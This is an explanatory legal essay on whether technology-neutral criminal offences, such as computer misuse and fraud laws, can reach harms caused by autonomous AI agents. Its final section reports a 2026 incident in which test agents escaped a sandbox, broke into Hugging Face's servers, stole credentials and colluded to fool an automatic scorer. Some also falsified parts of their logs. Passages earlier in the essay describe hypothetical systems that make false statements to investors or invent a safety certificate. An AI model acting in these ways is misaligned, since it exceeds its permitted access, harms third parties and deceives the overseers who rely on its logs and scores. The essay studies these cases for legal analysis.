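# Can technology-neutral laws reach harms caused by autonomous AI agents?

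## What are technology-neutral offences and autonomous AI agents?

A technology-neutral offence is a crime defined by what a person does, brings about or has in mind, without reference to the tool used. Murder, for example, is the same offence whether the killer uses a knife, a car or poison. Legislators favour such definitions because tools change faster than statutes. An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from someone and then chooses and carries out the steps itself, for instance by searching the web, sending e-mails or writing and running programs. The legal difficulty arises when an agent pursuing a lawful goal does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

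OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that in July 2026 a combination of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills internally in an isolated environment, and the models tried to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not then know which model was responsible. Running such a test is lawful, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted the models to enter another company's computers.

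An employee who broke into the same servers to cheat on a test could expect to be charged under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first enacted in 1986, or the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA). Both statutes make it a crime to enter a computer without permission, by whatever technical means. It is much harder to say whether either statute covers an intrusion that no human decided on, and the answer depends first on what a prosecutor has to prove.

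### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, and the prosecution has to prove every one. The conduct element (actus reus) is what the defendant did or caused. It can include circumstances, which are facts that make the act wrongful, and a result. In a computer intrusion, the conduct is accessing the computer, the circumstance is the lack of permission, and more serious versions of the offence also require a result, such as damage to data. The mental element (mens rea) is what the defendant intended, knew or risked at the time.

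The maxim that an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty is about a thousand years old, according to scholars cited by Foster (2021) in *Mens Rea*, an overview for the US Congress. Foster also separates the mental element from motive, since a defendant can be guilty with the best of motives. A lawful or even admirable goal is therefore no defence by itself.

Criminal lawyers rank mental states by how blameworthy they are. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan listed four in descending order: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Her definitions, summarised by the American Law Institute (2021) and SCOTUSblog, draw on the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states have borrowed from. Strict liability ranks below all four.

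| Level of fault | What the prosecution must prove | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (purpose) | The defendant consciously wanted the result | A man throws a stone at his neighbour's window in order to break it |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the relevant fact, or that the result was practically certain, whether or not he wanted it | A woman buys a bicycle from a man who has told her that he stole it |
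| Recklessness | The defendant saw a risk that it was unreasonable to take, and took it | A man sees that his fireworks may set fire to the shed next door, and lights them anyway |
| Negligence | The defendant fell below the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not he saw the risk | A driver pulls out without looking and hits a cyclist he never noticed |
| Strict liability | No fault on at least one element | A driver breaks the speed limit because, unknown to her, the speedometer reads low |

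The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for AI agents. For recklessness and the levels above it, the prosecution must prove what a particular person was thinking. For negligence, it compares the person's behaviour with a standard, and Foster accepts that "mental element" is an imprecise name for that. Legislatures use the two lowest levels, negligence and strict liability, sparingly. Foster notes that negligence is uncommon in US federal criminal law, where the Supreme Court has long been reluctant to infer it (certain water-pollution offences are an exception). Strict liability applies mainly to "public welfare" or regulatory offences.

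### Three meanings of "technology-neutral"

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that people who call for technology-neutral law mean different things by it. Three of those meanings are relevant to criminal offences.

The simplest way to make an offence technology-neutral is to define it without naming a technology. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law in London, used the term "technology indifference" for a rule that "applies equally well to the activity whatever technology is used", as quoted in Lilian Edwards's review of his work for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. The drafters of the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that opened for signature in 2001, had already taken this approach. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) describes a computer system as a device of hardware and software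 for the automatic processing of digital data. That description covers mainframes as well as phones designed after the treaty was drafted.

Others use the phrase to mean equal treatment of online and offline conduct. Reed called this "equivalence" and distinguished it from neutrality proper. Equivalence settles which legal principle should govern an online activity, while neutrality concerns the choice among rules that could implement that principle. His example of a single rule for both online and offline conduct is the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, which created an offence of disseminating terrorist publications and applied it to paper and electronic copies from the start. Regulators of telecoms and data use the phrase more broadly still. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, distinguished three regulatory meanings, including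 the principle that regulators should not pick technological winners, which has little to do with crime.

The remaining meaning of technology neutrality is wording that will last. The Council of Europe has credited neutral drafting with keeping its cybercrime treaty relevant as technology evolves. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) argued that legislators should abstract from particular technologies enough for a law to last, but still leave people sufficiently certain of what it requires. Lyria Bennett Moses was more sceptical. She argued that neutral drafting may secure proper treatment for the technologies that exist when a statute passes, but is ineffective once they change, and that it is better to aim for a legal system that can keep adjusting.

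A statute that names no particular technology can thus still become outdated because its drafters had a certain kind of machine in mind. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack looked for such assumptions in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. He found the text more neutral than one might expect of its time, but it still contained hidden assumptions about technology. He concluded that pure neutrality is largely a myth.

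### The tool and the person who uses it

Birnhack was looking for assumptions about machines, but criminal statutes usually also make an assumption about who is acting. A legislature can write an offence that covers any instrument and still assume that a human being, with a human mind, is using it.

In the cybercrime treaty, for example, the drafters clearly had in mind machines that run by themselves, since the explanatory report defines "automatic" as "without direct human intervention". Yet they gave computers only two roles in a crime, as the target of an attack or as the means of committing a traditional offence. The Council of Europe did foresee that criminals would increasingly be far from where their acts take effect, but it still had a human offender in mind.

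Technology-neutral wording causes no problem when a person uses an AI agent for a criminal purpose. For example, *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law (2024)*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge volume on robots and legal blame, says that a gun and an automated weapon that the offender has reprogrammed are both tools, and that the second weapon's intelligence makes no difference to guilt. By the same reasoning, a person who orders an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list is in no better legal position than one who picks the lock on the filing cabinet. Some offences, such as those that require bodily contact with the victim, need separate analysis, and the chapter recommends examining each one according to its wording and the interest it protects.

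Technology-neutral offences are harder to apply when no person had a criminal purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's computers without permission. This resembles the conduct element of an offence, but it is hard to find a person who intended it.

Reading a statute broadly will not necessarily make up for the lack of a guilty mind. A definition that omits the tool covers any tool, but where a US federal statute omits the mental element, courts ordinarily presume that there is one, as Foster explains, and typically require at least knowledge of the facts that separate wrongful from innocent conduct. Outside the regulatory offences, leaving the mental element out of a statute will therefore rarely remove the need to prove one.

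Modernising an offence can make it depend more on a person's state of mind. When Parliament rewrote the English law of fraud in 2006, Edwards noted in Jotwell, one of the problems was that online fraudsters rarely know what their victims are thinking. The new offence therefore depended solely on the fraudster's intention. That test works very well for a person who commits fraud through a website, but it is less obviously suited to a deception that an AI agent devises without its owner's knowledge.

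### AI agents and the people behind them

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the think tank Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines AI agents as systems that can independently plan and carry out a sequence of actions for a user without continuous human supervision. Developers typically add software called "scaffolding" to a large AI model so that it can browse the web, generate code or retrieve data. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into steps, chooses a place, searches for a room within the budget and books the flights. It may also negotiate the price with the hotel's own agent.

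Whether a system is autonomous enough to count as an agent is a matter of degree, and Interface treats it that way. A few facts matter most for criminal law. Somebody sets the agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it. Because nobody has programmed the steps in advance, the person who set the goal may learn of a step only after the agent has taken it. The agent is also not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission raises the option of giving AI systems legal personality, which it calls "perhaps radical". In ordinary legal usage, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for somebody else, and an AI agent is neither a person nor a company.

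Someone other than the agent must answer for what it does, if anyone is to. That could be the developer, the organisation that builds and trains the underlying model, or the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running on a task. OpenAI was both in July 2026. In everyday use they are often separate parties. For example, a travel firm may run its booking agent on a model it rents from a laboratory on another continent. Either may well be a company, which has no mind of its own, so courts need rules of attribution, by which they treat the acts and states of mind of certain people as those of the company.

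The Law Commission sets out seven stages in an AI supply chain, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and each may involve a separate firm, possibly in a separate country. In its example, a healthcare provider orders a diagnostic system from a contractor, the contractor adapts another company's model, and a specialist firm helps prepare the data. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem and expects it to get worse as agents delegate tasks to other agents. The division of labour also means people can disagree about who was careless. If an agent misreads a loosely worded instruction, one could argue that the user should have worded it better or that the developer should have built an agent that copes with ambiguity.

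### Why autonomy can leave nobody liable

The Law Commission's paper is the fullest official treatment of the problem in English law, although it is deliberately general and proposes no reforms. The Commission is mainly concerned about a liability gap, where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is liable for it. It attributes this risk to the autonomy and adaptiveness of modern AI. Autonomy is the ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. Both make a system harder to predict and control, and courts look largely at foreseeability and control when attributing harm to someone.

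A case can fail on causation. Many claims and some crimes require proof that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. The Commission gives the example of a household robot whose makers have followed every applicable standard, designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and run an enormous number of tests without an injury. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can establish why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or determined that the house would be cleaner if the child could not dirty it.

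The makers would argue that they could not have foreseen this. The Commission sees a difficulty with that defence, at least in a civil claim for negligence. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, the exact way the injury happens need not be, and a robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the child somehow. With AI, the Commission says, "unexpected outcomes are expected". But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they may have breached no duty, and then they are not liable in negligence however foreseeable the injury was. Interface similarly concludes that it may be difficult to hold anyone to account where neither developer nor user intended or reasonably foresaw the harm.

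The Commission's example for the mental element is closer to the Hugging Face intrusion, since it too involves a lawful goal and an unlawful method. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime, among other things, to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either intending to induce someone to enter into certain agreements or being reckless about whether it may do so. In the example, a company has an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products persuade more people to sign, and it starts making them. No human reads the messages before they go out.

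It would be hard to prove that the company knew of the false statements, so the prosecution would have to rely on recklessness. In English law, this usually requires that the defendant was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. The Law Commission anticipates the company replying that it knew the system was sending statements, but not that it was sending any particular one. The company might also reply that the risk may have seemed so remote, given how the developers had built and tested the system, that taking it was not unreasonable. If these replies succeed, there is no criminal liability, even though the false statements have induced people to invest.

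The first reply looks weaker than the Commission acknowledges. Elsewhere in the same paper, when discussing lawyers who cite invented cases, the Commission says it is well known that AI systems produce falsehoods. A company that left such a system unsupervised could hardly claim to have been unaware that it might make a false statement. The company might not have foreseen that the system would learn to mislead because misleading worked, and the example does not settle how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the risk. The Commission also assumes that the company "made" the statements its system issued, which a defendant would have every reason to dispute.

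Proving what went wrong is a separate difficulty, because even a system's designers may be unable to explain a given output. A victim will probably need expensive experts, and the technical details they would have to examine may be trade secrets. Long supply chains are a less novel problem. English judges have dealt with distant manufacturers since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, in which liability for a snail in a bottle of ginger beer fell on the producer and not the retailer. The Commission's narrower complaint is that nobody can yet say with confidence what duties each firm in an AI supply chain owes.

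The Commission also does not treat every gap as a defect. People and companies already cause harm for which nobody is liable, and most careless acts are not crimes. Whether a gap needs filling depends on why the law imposes liability, and the reasons differ between a claim for compensation and a prosecution. The Commission cites one scholar, Mark Dsouza, who wrote in 2021, five years before the intrusion at Hugging Face, that the criminal law already had the resources to cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

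## How have technology-neutral offences coped with new technology before?

Some past cases support Dsouza's confidence in the existing criminal law. Courts have convicted people of stealing electricity under statutes about stealing goods, and of damaging property when they had only erased computer programs. But in 1988 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to restore the convictions of two men who had broken into a national computer service, because the statute prosecutors relied on was about forgery.

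Legal scholars disagree about whether neutral drafting makes such failures rarer. Their debate has mostly been about copyright, telecoms and surveillance, and some of their arguments apply to criminal law better than others.

### What neutral drafting gains and costs

Laws written to last are usually less precise. Koops argued that the right balance depends on the purpose of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. He also suggested ways to ease the trade-off, such as combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing both periodically. Reed questioned whether neutrality was self-evidently good, and wanted lawmakers to work through a three-step process before choosing it.

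Neutral rules put much of the burden on the people who have to obey them. Maxwell and Bourreau point out that a company knows what to install when a regulation requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will work when the regulation requires a certain result. Some regulations deal with this by giving examples of qualifying technology. The guesswork is more serious in criminal law, because a person who guesses wrongly may go to prison.

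In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) explained why old rules stop fitting even when their drafters made no mistake. A new technology may need rules of its own. It may also leave people unsure how an existing rule applies, make the rule cover conduct it shouldn't or miss conduct it should, or remove the reason for having the rule at all. A careful drafter can prevent some of the uncertainty. In the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, the drafter can say in advance whether bicycles count, but can't settle doubts about things nobody has yet imagined.

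Her example of a word that became ambiguous in this way is "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic parent, so a rule giving custody to the mother didn't need to define the word. Afterwards it could refer to two different women. AI agents may make the idea of an offender similarly ambiguous, because legislators can no longer safely assume that whoever set a tool to work also chose what it would do.

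More abstract wording helps only up to a point. Bennett Moses imagines a law requiring cars to have anti-lock brakes. A drafter seeking neutrality would instead set a maximum stopping distance, which treats all existing brakes fairly but is unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Making the rule still more abstract would eventually produce a duty to act to preserve human life, which no manufacturer could follow. She concludes that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to share the work of keeping the law up to date.

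She also accepts that existing law often deals with new inventions without controversy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general rules of contract, injury, property and crime are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. In his view, courts adapt those rules case by case, while legislatures act too early, on poor information, and under pressure from established firms.

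The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Brad Greenberg argued that this wording defeats its own aims. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) sets out his four objections and replies to them. Greenberg's first objection is that Congress cannot predict the drawbacks of applying old rights to new technology. Second, the statute leaves much uncertain, and Congress is slow to clarify it because it supposes that a neutral law needs no updating. Third, judges look at the technology anyway. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let users download music without paying, yet the courts found different grounds of liability because the systems had different designs. Fourth, treating new businesses like old ones tends to favour the old ones.

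Greenberg proposed a statute that lists categories of technology. An agency would decide which technologies are equivalent to those listed, and most inventions that fit no category would be subject to a compulsory licence fee. Linford thinks Greenberg is mostly right about the problems. But a list of categories would give courts several blurred boundaries to argue over instead of one, and copyright owners might not know their rights until the agency decided. Linford would prefer courts to adjust the remedy, for instance by awarding a fee instead of banning the product. A criminal court has less freedom to do that, because it must decide whether to convict before it can pass a light sentence.

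Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). His main objection was that neutral laws cover too much in order to avoid covering too little. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap. The hearings had dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was neutral, and in 2005 a regulator extended the duty to broadband and internet telephony. By then, Ohm argued, the law was no longer connected to the evidence Congress had considered.

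Ohm wanted surveillance statutes to name a type of technology, one or two steps more general than a particular product, so that they would expire when the technology did. A statute on recording the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line could extend from landlines to mobile phones without amendment. It did not fit the internet, so the government had to go back to Congress for new powers. Ohm called this a technology sunset and thought it better than a fixed expiry date, which may come too early or too late.

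Ohm acknowledged that his proposal needs something to fall back on when a statute expires. In surveillance, one fallback is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and which the Supreme Court has generally read in technology-neutral terms since 1967. Another is the caution of telephone companies that fear lawsuits from their customers. Criminal law has no equivalent. US federal courts have disclaimed the power to create crimes since 1812, and English judges have given up that power too. When no existing offence covers what wrongdoers are doing, their conduct is lawful until the legislature acts. This is also a difficulty for Dickinson, because criminal courts have much less room for the case-by-case adaptation he admires in civil law.

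### Old offences and the first hackers

Long before computers existed, courts had to decide how broadly to read old offences. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court considered whether a dentist who had tampered with his electricity meter could be guilty of stealing electricity. According to Ronald Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, the court looked to the purpose of the theft provision, which was to protect an owner's assets. It treated electricity as an asset because people can control, transfer, accumulate and value it. The German imperial court had refused to extend theft to electricity in the 1890s, and Germany passed a separate statute in 1900.

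English judges had more trouble with information than with electricity. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of the proof of an examination paper, meaning to read it and put it back. The court held that he had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information was not property. Someone who copied a company's files would have had the same defence to a charge of theft.

Prosecutors did better with criminal damage, at least when the hacker had changed something. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 protects only tangible property. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), an employee had deliberately erased the programs from the plastic circuit card that controlled his employer's computerised saw. He argued that the programs were not tangible. The court agreed, but held that he had damaged the card, which was tangible and was useless until somebody spent time and money restoring it.

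In the mid-1980s, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used an engineer's identification number and password to get into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service, where they reached Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, among other things. Unauthorised access was not itself an offence, so prosecutors used the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. Under the Act, it is a crime to make a false "instrument" intending that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or someone else's disadvantage.

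Parliament had drafted the 1981 Act with computers in mind. An instrument could be a paper document, but also a disc, tape or other device that records or stores information by electronic or other means. Getting a machine to respond to a false instrument counted as getting a person to accept it. But the prosecution lacked an instrument. The one it proposed was the part of the Prestel computer that briefly held the number and password while the system checked them, before wiping them.

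A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). The Lords took recording or storing information to mean keeping it for an appreciable time so that it could be retrieved later. Lord Lane, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, had complained of a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into the words of the Act. The men had obtained access by a trick, which was not a crime, and he thought it was for Parliament to decide whether to make it one.

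The 1981 Act mentioned discs and tapes but was not limited to them. It failed because its drafters extended the idea of a forged document to electronics but kept the unstated assumption that a forgery lasts. They could hardly have noticed this assumption before somebody tried to log in with a stolen password. Birnhack found the same sort of hidden assumption in data protection law.

In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal applied the offence of criminal damage to hacking. Nicholas Whiteley had broken into the network connecting British universities and deleted and altered files. His lawyers argued that he had interfered only with information. The court held that the Criminal Damage Act 1971 required the property to be tangible, but not the damage. Whiteley had damaged the universities' disks by rearranging their magnetic particles, which made the disks less useful to their owners.

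By then, Parliament had chosen to deal with hackers through a specific offence rather than by stretching criminal damage. The CMA, which came into force after Whiteley's intrusions, provided that changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the computer's physical condition.

These cases depended on whether the intruder had left a lasting change in a physical object, which has little to do with why people object to hacking. None of the defendants could plausibly say he had not meant to do it. Judges were willing to be inventive in applying the conduct element to cards and disks, but no court in these cases stretched the mental element to fit a new machine.

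### How the CMA's drafters tried to make it last

After *Gold*, the Law Commission recommended new offences in a 1989 report, and Parliament passed the CMA the following year. To keep the law's wording from failing again, its drafters left "computer" undefined and built the basic offence in section 1 around a very small act. The Commission feared that any definition of "computer" would only provoke argument about what it covered. Wilson (2019), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, stresses that section 1 does not require anyone to obtain access. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to access programs or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised.

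A password that the computer holds for half a second and then rejects is enough under this wording, so *Gold* would have been an easy case. The first serious challenge came in 1991, when a man was tried for entering a 70 per cent discount for himself into a wholesaler's computerised till. The trial judge held that the offence required using one computer to break into another, and the man was acquitted. The Attorney General referred the point to the Court of Appeal, which held that the judge had been wrong because the section covers access to data in "any computer", including the one the defendant is using.

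The offence of interfering with data lasted less well. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* originally dealt with unauthorised "modification" of a computer's contents, a word that named no technology but described how attackers worked in 1990. Lawyers came to doubt whether the section covered every attack that overwhelms a computer with traffic, and Parliament rewrote it in 2006. The Act's long title still refers to "unauthorised access or modification", but the heading of section 3 now refers to unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer's operation, or with recklessness as to impairing it.

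Congress defined "computer" broadly in the CFAA. The definition lists electronic, magnetic, optical and electrochemical devices, plus any "other high speed data processing device". Ohm reads this list, despite its specific terms, as an attempt to cover everything. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), a federal appeals court applied the definition to a city's emergency radio system, which the defendant had jammed, and observed that it would also cover every mobile phone and iPod. The court said that legislators write general statutes because they know each year brings new developments.

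Wilson argues that the CMA has lasted by covering too much. The Law Commission wanted to protect the integrity of computers, but an owner can limit a user's authority to particular data, or through terms of service, so a breach of contract may become a crime merely because it involved a computer. He argues that section 1 now protects information in a way that the general criminal law never did, and may be displacing more specific offences because it is easier to prove. Ohm described the same exchange of too little coverage for too much in surveillance law. For intrusions by AI agents, this breadth helps the prosecutor only with the conduct element. An agent that breaks into a server causes a computer to perform a "function", however that word is defined.

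### The machine that nobody could deceive

The English law of deception assumed that whoever was deceived had a mind. The Theft Act 1968 made it an offence to obtain property by deception, and a separate offence to obtain a "pecuniary advantage" by deception, such as escaping a debt. Neither offence named a tool, so a swindler could commit them by letter, by telephone or in person. But a judge had said in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe that a false thing is true. Under that definition, a machine could not be deceived because it has no beliefs.

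Lawyers usually cite *Davies v Flackett*, from the early 1970s, for the proposition that a machine cannot be deceived. A motorist drove out of an automatic car park without paying while somebody else held up the barrier. Prosecutors charged him with obtaining a pecuniary advantage by deception and lost, because there had been no human being to deceive. The court did not have to decide whether a machine could be deceived, but lawyers came to treat the point as settled. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), an extradition case, the High Court accepted that the prevailing opinion was that a machine could not be deceived.

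The gap in the deception offences did little harm while machines sold only goods. Someone who uses a worthless foreign coin to get a chocolate bar from a vending machine commits theft, which the prosecution can prove without showing deception. Services were harder to deal with because the offence of theft does not cover them. By the early 2000s, people were also entering other people's card numbers on websites that no employee was watching.

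Parliament closed the gap in the Fraud Act 2006 with two changes. It made fraud by false representation depend on what the fraudster does and intends, whether or not anyone believes the lie or acts on it. It also expressly covered machines in section 2(5), under which a person makes a representation by submitting it in any form to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The government's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had considered such a provision unnecessary, but the government included one to remove the doubt.

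Suppose a man buys a train ticket online with a stolen card number. Under the 1968 Act, the prosecution had to show that he had deceived a person, but he had dealt only with software. Under the 2006 Act, he makes a representation when he submits the number, because he implies that he is entitled to use the card. He knows this is untrue, acts dishonestly and intends to gain a ticket, so he is guilty even if the website rejects the card.

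The old offence applied whatever tools the swindler used, but it assumed that the one deceived would be a human being. Once lawyers had noticed this assumption, Parliament could remove it in a single subsection. This is good evidence for Dickinson's view that general offences adapt, although the change required a statute and came more than thirty years after *Davies v Flackett*.

### Why a machine is harder to fit in as the wrongdoer

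Another subsection might not be enough to deal with AI agents. Suppose a shop has an agent write its advertisements, and the agent invents a safety certificate because certified products sell better. Parliament could provide that a company makes a representation whenever a system acting for it issues one. That would settle who made the statement, but nobody at the shop would have known that the certificate was invented.

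It would not make anyone guilty of fraud. The prosecution would still have to show that the person who made the representation was dishonest, knew that it was or might be untrue, and intended to gain by it or cause a loss. All of this was true of the buyer in the ticket example. Parliament could remove the requirement that a person be deceived because the buyer was just as dishonest, and so just as blameworthy, whether a clerk or a computer read the card number. The shop's case lacks the dishonesty, knowledge and intent that make fraud a serious crime.

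A drafter could also remove those requirements, but the offence would then be issuing false statements, whether or not anyone was dishonest, and it would catch careful shops along with careless ones. Treating the shop as if it had known would mean convicting it on the basis of knowledge that nobody there had. Punishing it for poor supervision would be more defensible, but that would be an offence of negligence and should have a different name and probably a lower sentence. Criminal law has offences of both kinds, so a redraft is possible. But each version makes a different choice about whom to blame and for what, whereas section 2(5) required no such choice.

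### What the cybercrime treaties require

The two main international treaties on cybercrime have gone furthest in removing assumptions about technology. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention, was drafted so that its offences would apply to future technologies as well as current ones. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, replaces the Budapest Convention's term "computer system" with the even broader "information and communications technology system". The basic access offence is nearly the same in both treaties, and close to that of the Computer Misuse Act (CMA).

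| Instrument | The machine | What the offender does | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, section 1 | A "computer", with no definition | Causes a computer to perform a function | Intends to secure access, and knows that it is unauthorised |
| Budapest Convention, article 2 | Any device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically under a program | Gains access to all or part of a system without right | Acts intentionally; states may also require a dishonest intent |
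| UN Convention, article 7 | Any device, or group of connected devices, that gathers, stores and automatically processes data under a program | Gains access to all or part of a system without right | Acts intentionally; states may also require a dishonest intent |

Both treaties avoid the problem that English law had with deceiving machines. The Budapest Convention defines computer-related fraud as causing somebody to lose property by manipulating data or interfering with a system, so the offence does not require anyone to have been deceived. The UN Convention covers the same conduct, as well as using a system to deceive a person.

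Both treaties still require intentional conduct for each of these offences, and fraud also requires a dishonest purpose. The Budapest drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and their report describes the list of offences as a minimum. A country may therefore punish reckless or negligent intrusions too. But other countries may not have the same offence, which matters when an agent's operator and the server the agent enters are in different countries.

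The Budapest Convention also requires states to make companies liable (article 12), including where a manager's lack of supervision made an offence possible. But the lack of supervision must have allowed "a natural person" under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. If a company failed to supervise an AI agent that broke into a computer system, and no employee committed an offence, the article does not require the state to hold the company liable.

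## What have AI agents done that nobody told them to do?

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into strangers' computers, or tried to. No employee had chosen the targets, whereas the Budapest Convention's drafters expected that when a company's poor supervision allowed an offence, an employee would be the one to commit it.

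To apply an offence to these cases, a court would need to know what people had asked the agents to do, which precautions those people had removed, what harm followed and how much warning they'd had. Most of this information comes from the organisations responsible, which have an interest in presenting their mistakes as technical ones. But they also hold the logs, and some have made admissions that would help a prosecutor.

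### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures whether an agent can find a flaw in software and write a program to exploit it. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. To measure the most its models could do, the company ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it said it had also made the models less inclined to refuse. The models lacked the standing instructions that encourage the public versions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed risky steps before the agents took them.

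OpenAI relied on isolation for safety. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI gives the following dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
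| 8 July | Agents taking the test gain access to the public internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 July | Agents get Hugging Face's servers to disclose secret credentials, and later that day run their own commands on the servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several clusters of servers and copy private files, including one of 731 megabytes from a similar hacking test |
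| 13 July | Agents download private source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | After an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems, OpenAI starts shutting the test down |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
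| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role publicly |

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

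The harm to Hugging Face itself was more serious. The agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for the site. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to the police. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts that other people held with other companies, though these intrusions were smaller.

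Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack with its own monitoring. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had been inside Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert on 19 July was about later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

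Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reasoning these agents wrote as they worked showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, largely to help the other agents cheat.

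OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, which was the part of their behavior that OpenAI had intended.

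A trial would probably rely on the agents' logs, which may not be entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and did not check its report or its handling of the incident. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

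### Tests by other developers

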